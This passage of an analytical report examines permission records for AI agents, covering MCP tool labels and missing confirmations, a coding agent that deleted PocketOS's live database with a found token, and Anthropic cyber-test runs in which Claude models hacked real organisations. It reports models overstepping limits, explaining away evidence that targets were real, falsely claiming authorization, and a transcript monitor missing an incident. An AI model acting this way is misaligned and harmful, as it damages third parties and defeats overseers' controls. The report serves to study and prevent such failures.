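Even that 3.1% may make little difference. A host that follows the defaults already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so adding the label "destructive" gives it no reason to behave differently. The label can change such a host's behaviour only when the maker marks a tool as non-destructive, as makers had done for roughly 10% of the tools. A host has most reason to doubt this label, because the user may lose data if it is wrong, whereas a wrong "destructive" label leads only to an unnecessary prompt.

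One publisher skews the totals. Its 1,274 servers supplied 44,227 tools, 45.0% of the census, and every one of them had all four labels. Without that publisher, the share of tools with at least one label falls from 74.0% to 52.8%, and the share with all four falls from 61.7% to 30.3%. Excluding it barely changes the figures for informative labels. Of the remaining tools, 11.7% had a meaningful destructive label and 3.2% had one that marked the tool as destructive. The impression that most makers label their tools therefore comes largely from one publisher's template, but useful warnings are scarce among other publishers' tools too.

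Labels are even rarer in other samples. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) took a random sample of 400 servers from those that users install on their own machines. Fewer than half would start, and 58.8% of the 2,766 tools on those that did had no labels. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found labels on only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%) from 100 popular servers.

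In Afsar's sample, 72 servers had labels on every tool, 122 had labels on none, and no server had labels on only some. This suggests that makers decide once for a whole server whether to label its tools, or that the template they use determines it. Makers who do label seem to put some thought into it, since about three quarters of the servers in the census with several tools and at least one label used more than one combination of labels.

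### Descriptions that don't match the code

Trofimov and Novikov's census can't show whether the labels are true, because they called no tools. The closest evidence concerns the descriptions that accompany the labels. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* covers 19,200 tools written in Python and found mismatches between description and code on 35% of servers.

The researchers built a program that extracts a tool's description and collects the code behind it, following calls to other functions up to three levels deep. A language model then compares the two. When the researchers asked whether the description and code were consistent, the model caught only 47% of the mismatches in a hand-checked set of 400 tools. When they asked whether the two were inconsistent, it caught all of them, but about a fifth of its reports were false alarms. They then asked both questions and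 had the model weigh the two explanations whenever the answers conflicted. On the same set, this method caught 97% of the mismatches, and 96% of its reports were correct.

The program reported mismatches in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had a description. The true rate is probably a little higher. The researchers hand-checked 200 of the tools that the program had passed and found mismatches in 5. At that rate, the program would have missed about 380 mismatched tools among all those it passed, compared with about 75 false alarms among those it reported.

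The most common fault, in 35% of the cases, was a description that overstated what the code did. One tool placed orders on a trading exchange called MAX. According to its description, a confirmation prompt "requires explicit user approval before execution". The code contained no such prompt and placed the order immediately. An agent builder who believed the description would have had good reason not to add their own prompt.

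### Who asks before a destructive call

The order tool is an extreme case, because its maker promised a check that didn't exist. Far more often, makers promise no check, and the question is whether anyone does one. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this on both sides of the protocol in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They counted a tool as destructive if some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. By that definition, the shop's refund and email tools are destructive.

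For the servers, the researchers began with 17,554 eligible code repositories from the official registry. They took the 200 with the most stars on GitHub, added 800 at random and read the code without running it. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools and flagged those that looked destructive, for example because their names began with "delete" or "send". The researchers drew 366 of the flagged tools for closer reading. Two language models from different companies independently classified each tool, and a third model resolved disagreements. The models classified 269 as destructive.

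They also sorted the tools by what the server does before a destructive action. After weighting the sample, Yao and colleagues estimate these shares of all destructive tools:

- 70% have neither a confirmation nor a destructive label.
- 20% have a destructive label but no confirmation.
- 8.9% have a confirmation that the model can give by itself, for example by adding "confirm=true" to the call.
- 0.2% ask the user through the host where possible, and run anyway where it isn't.
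- 0.5% refuse to run unless a person has answered.

The first two groups together make up the study's main estimate for servers, that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server's side (95% confidence interval 82–95%). The split of that 90% between labelled and unlabelled tools is much less certain, and the share with neither a label nor confirmation could be anywhere from 43% to 88%. One reason is that the rule-based program failed to flag 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories that the researchers checked in full, so they had to correct the estimate.

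The coding seems sound. Two people labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers, and they agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58. Where they disagreed about whether a tool was destructive, the models' label was always the stricter one. For example, the models labelled renaming a project as destructive.

Only 36 of the 1,000 repositories mentioned elicitation, and 19 of them contained a total of 168 tools that used it by default before a destructive action. When the host couldn't relay the question to the user, 38 of these tools did not run, 30 ran without asking, and the other 100 accepted a flag that the model could set.

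Yao and colleagues studied 41 popular open-source hosts, of which 25 were finished applications and 16 were agent SDKs, kits from which developers build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced how each host handles an ordinary tool call in a default setup, and a second agent from another company repeated this for 20 hosts with the same results. Seven hosts, including VS Code and Gemini CLI, ask the user for approval. Codex CLI bases approval on the labels, and Qwen Code leaves it to a language model. The remaining 32 hosts, made up of 16 applications and all 16 SDKs, have no approval step by default.

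The destructive label made no difference in 39 of the 41 hosts. Some prompt the user whether or not a tool has the label, and the rest don't prompt at all. In a test of seven hosts, one application and four SDKs deleted a note titled "old draft" from a test server without asking anyone. On a version of the server that required a confirmation flag, the model supplied the flag.

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and worked out whether a person would have to approve a call. In 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications, no approval was required. The host prompted the user in 31.9%, and the server did in less than 3%. Because servers so rarely prompt the user, the share of pairs without approval depends mostly on which hosts are included. It rises to 74.9% when the SDKs are included, and falls to 47.5% when seven closed-source applications, such as Claude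 Code and Cursor, are added to the original 25. These figures give popular and obscure applications equal weight and assume default settings, though a firm can switch approval on, so they don't show how often real users lose data.

### How one label leaves the duty with nobody

Yao and colleagues quote the developers of a server that connects agents to QGIS, a mapping program. The server skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls ...". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly advises that hosts should require explicit confirmation for tools with the destructive label. A developer who has read this could add the label and believe that the safety work is done.

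Host developers can give equally good reasons for leaving the matter to others. Under the specification, they must not trust labels from unknown servers, and servers must "implement proper access controls". SDK makers can also say that they don't know what their customers will build. Of the 16 SDKs, 12 let a developer add an approval step but leave it off by default, so whoever writes the final application decides whether to use it.

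A server and a chat application can each handle confirmation in a defensible way, yet together let a destructive call run without approval. One database server in the registry has a tool that deletes a whole database. The tool asks the user to confirm through elicitation, but goes ahead if the host doesn't support it. LibreChat, a chat application, doesn't support elicitation by default and doesn't prompt the user before tool calls. If someone connects the two, the model can delete the database without anyone's approval, even though the server's developers wrote a confirmation step and the specification recommends one.

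Everyone can therefore see the same destructive label while each side reads it as making the other responsible. The label meets one of the four tests for a shared record, since all the parties are referring to the same thing, but it fails another because their different readings prevent the work from getting done. Joseph Grinnell's specimen tags at the Berkeley museum didn't have this problem, because a tag recorded where someone had caught an animal and readers didn't have to act on it. The destructive label is useful only if somebody acts on it, and a true-or-false value can't specify who should.

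There is less evidence about developers' motives than about their code. Yao and colleagues report that some developers whose servers act without asking for confirmation say they expect hosts to check, but most of the tools have no such statement. Some developers may never have thought about confirmation, and others may have copied their labels from a template. The maintainers treat the issue as unsettled, and a Model Context Protocol working group lists among its open questions how labels should interact with trust, security and human approval.

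### Would better defaults solve the problem?

One could argue that the labels are fine and the hosts' defaults are wrong. MCP already classes an unlabelled tool as destructive, so hosts would only have to treat it that way. Yao and colleagues calculated the effects of this change and two others, and the table gives their results for the 25 applications.

| Change | Destructive tools: runs with no approval | Destructive tools: server refuses because it can't ask | Harmless tools: user has to answer a prompt |
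|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host supports elicitation | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses to run unless it can ask | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Out of 1,000 pairs of a host application and a destructive tool, 607 currently let the tool run without approval. If every host supported elicitation, 567 still would, because a host can only relay a server's request for confirmation, and hardly any servers send one. If every host prompted for approval by default, the number would fall to 54. In those pairs, the tool's maker has labelled it harmless and the tool has no confirmation step of its own.

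The default prompt is clearly the most effective of these changes that leave the tools usable, and the reply is right to that extent. But it also adds many unnecessary prompts. Among harmless tools that the rule-based program had flagged as suspicious, the share of pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt rises from about a third to more than four fifths. People may stop reading prompts that are nearly always unnecessary. An unlabelled tool that only looks up an order would also trigger a prompt, so the shop's staff might have to approve every lookup until the maker of the order system added a read-only label.

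Makers would then have a reason to label their tools as harmless even when they aren't. Users complain about prompts, and a maker could remove them by changing one value that nobody checks. The 5.4% is calculated from today's labels, which most hosts ignore, so it might change. It is also too low, because it leaves out the destructive tools that the program failed to flag. With these included, the figure across all 41 hosts is at least 10.6%. A host could avoid relying on the labels by prompting for everything, but then the labels wouldn't help it decide when to ask.

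Confirmation prompts are also a problem for agents that run unattended. The shop may want its agent to answer the support inbox overnight, when nobody is there to approve a $40 refund. In the test runs, Codex CLI refused to delete the note when it ran without a user, which is safe but leaves the work undone. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol report that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, which restricts what the agent can reach. A token that can't refund more than $100 would be more useful to the shop overnight than any prompt.

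If every server refused when it couldn't ask, no unapproved calls would go through, but most of the destructive tools would be unusable, as 71.0% of the pairs would end in a refusal. Some of those refusals would be pointless. In 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts, the host asks and the user approves, but the server refuses because it can't see that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so that a server needs to refuse only when nobody has asked, though the server would have to trust the host's declaration.

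Better defaults would thus close most of the gap in applications that have a user at the screen, by giving the duty to the host whatever the destructive label's value. The maintainers take a similar view of labels. They write that a label that is useful only when it is true is really a contract, and belongs in software that enforces it.

### What an auditor can and cannot verify

An auditor can easily see which labels a tool has today by requesting the server's list of tools. To find out whether the host uses those labels, the auditor can read the host's code and settings or try a harmless call on a test account.

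The list has to be the one the agent receives, however. The specification allows a server to offer different tools to callers with different permissions, so an auditor who connects with their own account may see a different set. The list can also change over time, and the official registry keeps no record of earlier labels. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 72,606 of the registry's version records and found no tool definitions. If the auditor asks in September how the payment company labelled its refund tool in March, the shop will need a dated copy that it or someone else saved.

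The registry's other information is unstable too. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed what they advertise while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes may be harmless rewording, but 370 servers had redirected their users' calls to a different internet host under the same registry name. MCP doesn't alert people who have already installed a server when this happens.

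To check whether a label is true, an auditor needs the tool's code or a safe way to test the tool. Code is often available for servers that run on the deployer's own machines, but in August 2026 Afsar found that 49.7% of the servers in the registry were available only as remote services. The makers of these servers may publish source code, but an auditor can't tell from a public repository which version is running on the maker's computers. If the auditor finds a false description, it is worth checking the server's other tools too, because about 8% of the servers in the study of descriptions and code accounted for 60% of the mismatches.

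The labels don't cover many of the auditor's questions. They have no field for an amount or a recipient, so a tool that refunds at most $5 and one that refunds any charge in full can have identical labels. They also don't show whether a refund went through if the connection failed before the reply arrived. With a truthful idempotent label, the host would know not to retry blindly, but Trofimov and Novikov point out that no label provides a way to look up the outcome.

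The labels also don't record whether anyone approved a particular call. The auditor needs logs for that, and logs can mislead. An entry with "confirm=true" doesn't prove that a person approved the call, because the model may have added it. An "accept" from elicitation can also be ambiguous. For sensitive matters such as payments, the server sends the user to a web page instead of showing a form in the host. The host records "accept" when the user agrees to open the page, but it gets no direct report of what the user did there. To find out whether the shop's manager approved the $400 refund or closed the page, the auditor would have to ask the payment company.

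## The PocketOS deletion: an access token that allowed more than its owner knew

Most hosts ignore the labels on a tool, but a service uses an access token to decide whether to carry out a request. In April 2026 a coding agent used such a token to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small firm that provides reservation and payment software to car rental companies. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but its hosting provider, Railway, accepted it for any operation.

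### What happened on 24 April

Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a one-line "volumeDelete" request. The volume held the live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

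The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April, wrote that it had happened "yesterday afternoon" and called 23 April the day before it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) instead lists it under 27 April, and Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", although 25 April was a Saturday.

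On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

Railway recovered the deleted data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News his team had restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane gave the same figure. But he had also written that he alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes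 of the deletion and got a reply, so the 30-minute figure excludes most of the delay.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's fullest account of the deletion, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane about the request but not about the backups. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, because Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

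The coverage doesn't include Cursor's account. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and ABC News had asked both for comment. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might destroy a production environment. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, interpreted the same documentation as a weaker promise. Cursor asks a person to approve each call to another company's tool, unless the user has put that tool on an allowlist. The agent sent its request from the command line, and Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS had turned off approval for such commands. If it had, Cursor would be less to blame.

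### One token, three readings

An access token is a string of characters that a program sends with a request to show that it has permission. PocketOS's was a bearer token, which a service accepts from anyone who presents it. A token's scope can limit where it works, such as in a single project, or what it can do there, such as reading but not deleting.

The tokens that Railway's customers created for their own scripts were limited only by place. An account token worked everywhere in the customer's account, a workspace token in one workspace, and a project token in one project or a single environment within it. PocketOS had an account token, which each party understood differently:

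- To PocketOS, it was a key for adding and removing web domains. Crane writes that the firm had "no idea" it could do anything else.
- To Railway's API, the interface that receives requests from programs, it was a valid credential for any operation. Abdelwahab explains that the API treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from an automated deployment script.
- To the agent, it was a key that would work. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only".

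The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted because, as the Daily WTF points out, a language model asked to explain its actions produces plausible text from whatever is in the conversation. Still, if the agent did make that guess, nothing in the token would have corrected it.

Crane had a purpose in mind for the token, but Railway's code determined what it could do, and no shared field recorded both. Railway let customers choose where a token worked but not which operations it was for. Even if Crane had named the token "domains", the name wouldn't have made the API refuse a deletion. Nobody asked PocketOS what its token was for, whereas the Berkeley museum's standardized forms at least required collectors to write down where they had caught an animal.

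The agent's written instructions were also ambiguous. The rule it quoted afterwards was never to run destructive "git commands" unless the user asked. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command, so the rule's wording doesn't cover it. Crane and the agent, in its later explanation, both treat the deletion as a breach, and the rule's author probably intended it to cover such deletions.

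### Was PocketOS careless, or did nobody warn it?

The Daily WTF blames PocketOS for leaving a key where an agent could find it, not understanding how its backups worked and keeping its data and backups with one provider. It also accuses the firm of putting the key in source control, the shared store of a project's code. That detail is doubtful, since Crane mentions only an unrelated file and Abdelwahab describes a token stored on the user's machine. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security firm Acalvio, asks in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) why anyone gave an agent production credentials "without a circuit breaker".

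The criticism about storage holds even if Crane is right about everything else. A key that can only remove domains can still take a firm's services offline, so it shouldn't be in a plain file that an agent can read.

Crane replies that PocketOS would never have stored the token there if it had known what the token could do, and that Railway gave no warning when the firm created it. Railway largely concedes the second point. Abdelwahab writes that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest option produced a token with more access than the work required. The Daily WTF's writer, who has little sympathy for PocketOS, tried creating a project token and found no prominent warning and no way to limit what the token could do. Three months before the deletion, Railway (2026) had described customers creating tokens for other platforms and having to "hope they didn't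 mess up the permissions".

The documentation is less favourable to Crane. Customers got the broadest token by leaving the team field blank, but an older version of Railway's *Use the Public API* explained that such a token would "have access to all your resources" and told users not to share it. Anyone who read this would have known that the token gave access to production data, though perhaps not that "access" included immediate and permanent deletion.

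Crane overstates the problem when he writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited power. PocketOS could have chosen a project token, which would have kept the agent out of its other projects. But according to the Daily WTF, a project token can do anything within its environment, so one made for production domains could also have deleted production volumes. That undermines Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed", because even a project token gives more access than managing domains requires.

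The deletion required both faults. PocketOS's storage let the agent obtain an access token, and Railway's design let a token for domains delete a database. The design fault is more basic, because owners decide how carefully to guard a token partly by what they think it can do. Specialists can also misjudge what a credential allows. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an October attack in which one of Railway's internal systems accepted a stolen credential that Railway had intended only for completing software builds.

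### What a token with explicit scopes would have shown

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password or a permanent key. The application requests named scopes, the provider lists them on a consent screen, and the user accepts or refuses them. The provider then issues a token for the scopes the user accepted.

Railway launched its version in January 2026, mainly for applications made by other firms. Its scopes combine a place, such as a project, with a role. For example, Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* lists "project:viewer" and "project:member", which give an application a viewer's or a member's access to the projects the user selects.

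If PocketOS had managed its domains through an application with the "project:member" scope, the consent screen would have shown Crane the application's name and level of access, and he would have had to pick which projects it could access. He would also have had a reason to ask what else a member can do, because none of the listed scopes covers only domains.

Using this token might also have prevented the deletion. On Railway's support forum, an employee told a customer who couldn't delete a service that an OAuth token needs an admin scope for deletions, whereas personal API tokens "bypass that check entirely". The agent had found a token of the second kind. If the same rule applies to volumes, Railway would have refused the agent's request had it been made with an OAuth token under "project:member".

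An auditor could learn more from an OAuth token too. The sample response in Railway's documentation includes the granted scopes and the token's lifetime, which is one hour. But the scope "project:member" doesn't identify the project, so the auditor would also need Railway's record of what the user selected. A scope can also overstate the token's actual access. If an application requests admin access but the user is only a member, the token gets a member's access.

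Even the list of scopes an auditor finds depends on which source they check. *Scopes & User Consent* doesn't include "project:admin", but Railway's guide for AI agents does. The guide directs readers to a list that Railway's server generates, "so it is never behind".

RFC 9396, an internet standard that Torsten Lodderstedt, Justin Richer and Brian Campbell published in 2023, allows much more specific requests. Instead of a short name like "project:member", the application sends a structured object. Its one compulsory field, "type", identifies the kind of permission, and each provider defines its own types. Optional common fields cover the actions, the locations, the kinds of data and the particular resource. A provider can add others, such as an amount and a recipient for payments. For PocketOS, an invented request might look like this:

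```json
{
  "type": "web_domains",
  "actions": ["add", "remove"],
  "identifier": "pocketos-production"
}
```

The provider must reject a type it doesn't recognise and must return the token together with the details of what it granted. Crane's purpose and Railway's rule would then be in the same object, which Crane and Railway could both read. The table compares the three kinds of token.

| | Account token | OAuth token with "project:member" | Token from the request above |
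|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner sees when granting it | A choice of where it works | The application, its role and the selected projects | Two operations on domains in one project |
| What an auditor can establish | It covers the whole account, with no list of operations | The role and expiry, plus the projects if Railway supplies its records | The permitted operations and the project |
| Result of "volumeDelete" | Railway deletes the volume | Railway refuses, if volumes follow the rule for services | Railway refuses, if its code enforces the type |

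The last cell includes an "if" because the standard governs how the parties express a permission, but the provider still has to write code that checks every request against it. A provider could also define a single action called "manage" that covers everything, which would leave the owner little better off than with an account token. There are also some conditions the provider can't check. A token for the shop's refund agent could include a field for damaged goods, but the payment company can't see whether a lamp is broken.

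A provider can define permissions for individual operations without using RFC 9396. In January 2026, the network and security company Cloudflare added a permission that lets a token revoke users' sessions without giving it broader power to change an organisation's settings (Cloudflare, 2026). Railway could similarly offer a permission that covers only domains.

### What Railway changed

Since August 2025, Railway had given customers 48 hours to restore a volume they deleted through its dashboard (Railway, 2025), but the API request that the agent used still deleted volumes immediately. On 1 May 2026, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced the same 48-hour period for deletions through the API. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups as well.

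Crane had wanted a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete alone. The Daily WTF was sceptical, because most cloud providers don't ask for confirmation when a program presents a valid credential. Delaying deletion fits automated work better, since a script can continue without waiting for a person. But a delay only helps if someone notices the deletion in time, and it doesn't stop an agent from copying data or sending it elsewhere.

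Abdelwahab also promised to look again at how customers choose tokens. By December 2026, Railway explained more explicitly in its *Public API* that an account token can perform "any API action you're authorized to do". But customers creating their own tokens could still choose only an account, workspace or single-environment token. A firm that wants a script to manage its production domains must therefore give it a token that allows far more than that.

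## "No internet access": a sentence that misled Anthropic, its test contractor and the model

PocketOS misjudged a token that had no field for its purpose. In cybersecurity tests that the contractor Irregular built for Anthropic, the written record was clear but wrong. During the first half of 2026, Claude models received prompts stating that they had no internet access, although the machines they worked on were connected. In seven test runs, the models broke into the systems of real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

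All of this happened in testing, with no customers using the models. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking because Anthropic wanted to measure what they could do.

### Four incidents in seven runs

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where to look for the flag. The environment was in fact connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and writes that neither firm knew about the connection.

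Anthropic began to look for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents. By 30 July it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, staff who were assembling transcripts for an outside investigation came across a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, but found no other case as severe. The four incidents were:

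- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, which removed it within an hour. By then 15 outside systems had run it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
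- An internal research model broke into one outside company's systems. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to a third party's system and read one person's personal information.

The Opus 4.6 run involved a second failure. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable, so it tried to end the task with a command meant for that. The command didn't work because Anthropic had misconfigured the software that ran the test. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

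### What each firm could have checked

Anthropic developed the models and supplied the sentence about internet access. Irregular built the environment and helped run it, so it was the closest thing to a deployer, although it usually assesses other firms' models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated afterwards as an outsider, much as an auditor would.

Nobody could tell from the prompt whether the network was closed. Either firm could have found out by trying to reach an outside website from the test machines, and Anthropic concedes that careful checks like this would have helped. But an open connection wouldn't necessarily have looked like a mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that some realistic exercises need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. An engineer who noticed the connection would have needed a written record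 of which kind of exercise this was.

The firms' accounts still differ. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, where the fictional company's name matched a real web domain, but Anthropic writes that each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular also says that the model's instructions gave the internal addresses where it should find its target, whereas Anthropic says that no prompt specified which systems were in scope. Both statements about the instructions could be true, because instructions can give a model addresses to start from without forbidding it to go elsewhere.

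### A description and a rule

"You do not have internet access" is a factual claim that can be false, whereas "You should not access the internet" is a rule that applies whether or not the network is open.

| Sentence in the prompt | If the network is closed | If the network is open |
|---|---|---|
| "You do not have internet access" | True | False, and a reason to think that any website the model reaches is simulated |
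| "You should not access the internet" | Nothing left to forbid | Still forbids the model to use the connection |

A false description can be worse than none. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the malicious software would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine. A model that has been told it has no internet access has at least some reason to look for such explanations.

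The same difference matters for the shop's refund agent. If the prompt says "You cannot refund more than $150" and the tool accepts a $400 refund, the agent learns that the sentence is false and might infer that somebody has raised the limit. The instruction "Do not refund more than $150" would still apply if the tool accepted the larger refund.

A rule has its own weakness because it contains no information about the network. An auditor who reads "You should not access the internet" can't tell whether anything would have stopped the model, since a prompt is only an instruction. The auditor also needs a description of the network and evidence that someone tested it. "No internet access" is therefore a good entry in an engineer's configuration record, provided that somebody has tried the connection. In these tests, the model received an unchecked description with no accompanying limit.

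### Anthropic's rules for its testing partners

On 31 August, Anthropic published rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks these partners to do the following, among other things:

- State in every prompt what is in and out of scope, including the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use.
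- Phrase the limits as instructions and not as claims about the environment.
- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify its configuration before every evaluation.
- Confirm beforehand that the model can actually complete the challenge, because models often look elsewhere when a target is offline.
- Run a monitor that knows the scope, alerts a person to any violation and ends the run.

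Anthropic says that it follows the same rules internally and that outside testing has resumed under them. If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic and the partner are to work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope.

Under these rules, the model, the monitor and the engineers all use one statement of scope. It instructs the model, the monitor compares each action with it, and the engineers can check the network against it. This is close to what Star and Griesemer found at the Berkeley museum, where people put a shared object to different uses and followed a common method for recording it. It also improves on the "destructive" label in the Model Context Protocol, which doesn't specify what anyone should do about it.

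Some gaps remain. The rule about verifying the configuration doesn't specify who should do it, although the partner seems the obvious candidate. Irregular promises a clearer process for documenting each exercise's setup and assumptions with its customers, but Irregular and a customer could agree on a document that neither has tested. Checking beforehand that the challenge is solvable might not have prevented two of the four incidents, because those exercises became impossible only after they had begun. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the Opus 4.6 version disabled its own target.

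### Was the sentence really to blame?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mainly in the test setup. The models treated real systems as simulated because the prompt had misinformed them, and Anthropic called this arguably reasonable.

In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic withdrew part of this and acknowledged that the July account had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify one's actions) and recklessness (a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic still regards the configuration error as the immediate cause.

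The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers took each tool result from the incident and showed it, without the rest of the run, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems, so the model could recognise a real system when it had no task to finish. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly identified incoming evidence as real in about 1% of cases, called it part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in the rest.

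A model that explains away evidence might also explain away a rule in a permission record. The researchers used resampling to find out what would have changed the models' behaviour. They returned to a point in the transcript, edited what the model had just read and let the model continue from there many times.

| Model | What the researchers added | Share of samples in which the model went on |
|---|---|---|
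| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a years-old business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the target system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the scope, just before the next step | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 60% |

The results for Opus 4.7 support making authorization clearer. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already accepted that it was. In 75% of its answers to researchers' questions, the model claimed to be authorized to access the company's system. When they asked who had authorized it, it admitted every time that its actions weren't permitted. A banner with a plain prohibition clarified what the model was authorized to do, and most of what it still did after the banner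 was only reading.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the network was real raised the share of samples in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about as often as before. A fresh reminder of the scope usually stopped it, but the effect faded within a few turns. This fading is a concern because the August rules put the scope in the prompt, and Irregular reports that the incidents usually began late in a run, often after hundreds of turns.

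The fading may exaggerate the problem, because the reminder had to interrupt a plan that was already under way. A limit stated at the start might prevent the model from forming the plan. None of these experiments ran the same exercise from the beginning with each of the two sentences, which would test this directly.

Anthropic came closer with simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside a stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates probably overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because the program that ran the exercises was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and any model that reasoned its surroundings were simulated was right. Still, stating the scope clearly did not reliably keep the models within it.

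Two other results complicate a simple preference for rules over descriptions. When researchers inserted a line saying that a host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 abandoned its original route in every sample, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A true and specific description can apparently restrain a model if it arrives at the right moment. And when the instructions allowed the research model to end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone, so a permission record might usefully include permission to stop.

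The claim that the internet was simulated could also have misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reviews transcripts afterwards. Anthropic tested whether this monitor would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which kept describing the environment as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. A monitor that relies on the agent's description of the environment can repeat the agent's mistake, which is a good argument for giving the monitor the scope separately.

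### A British test with deliberate internet access

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, help distinguish between the two explanations, because AISI had connected the models to the internet on purpose. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes AISI's technical report as calling the access a "deliberate part" of the testing. According to the report, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

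Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst of these runs, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

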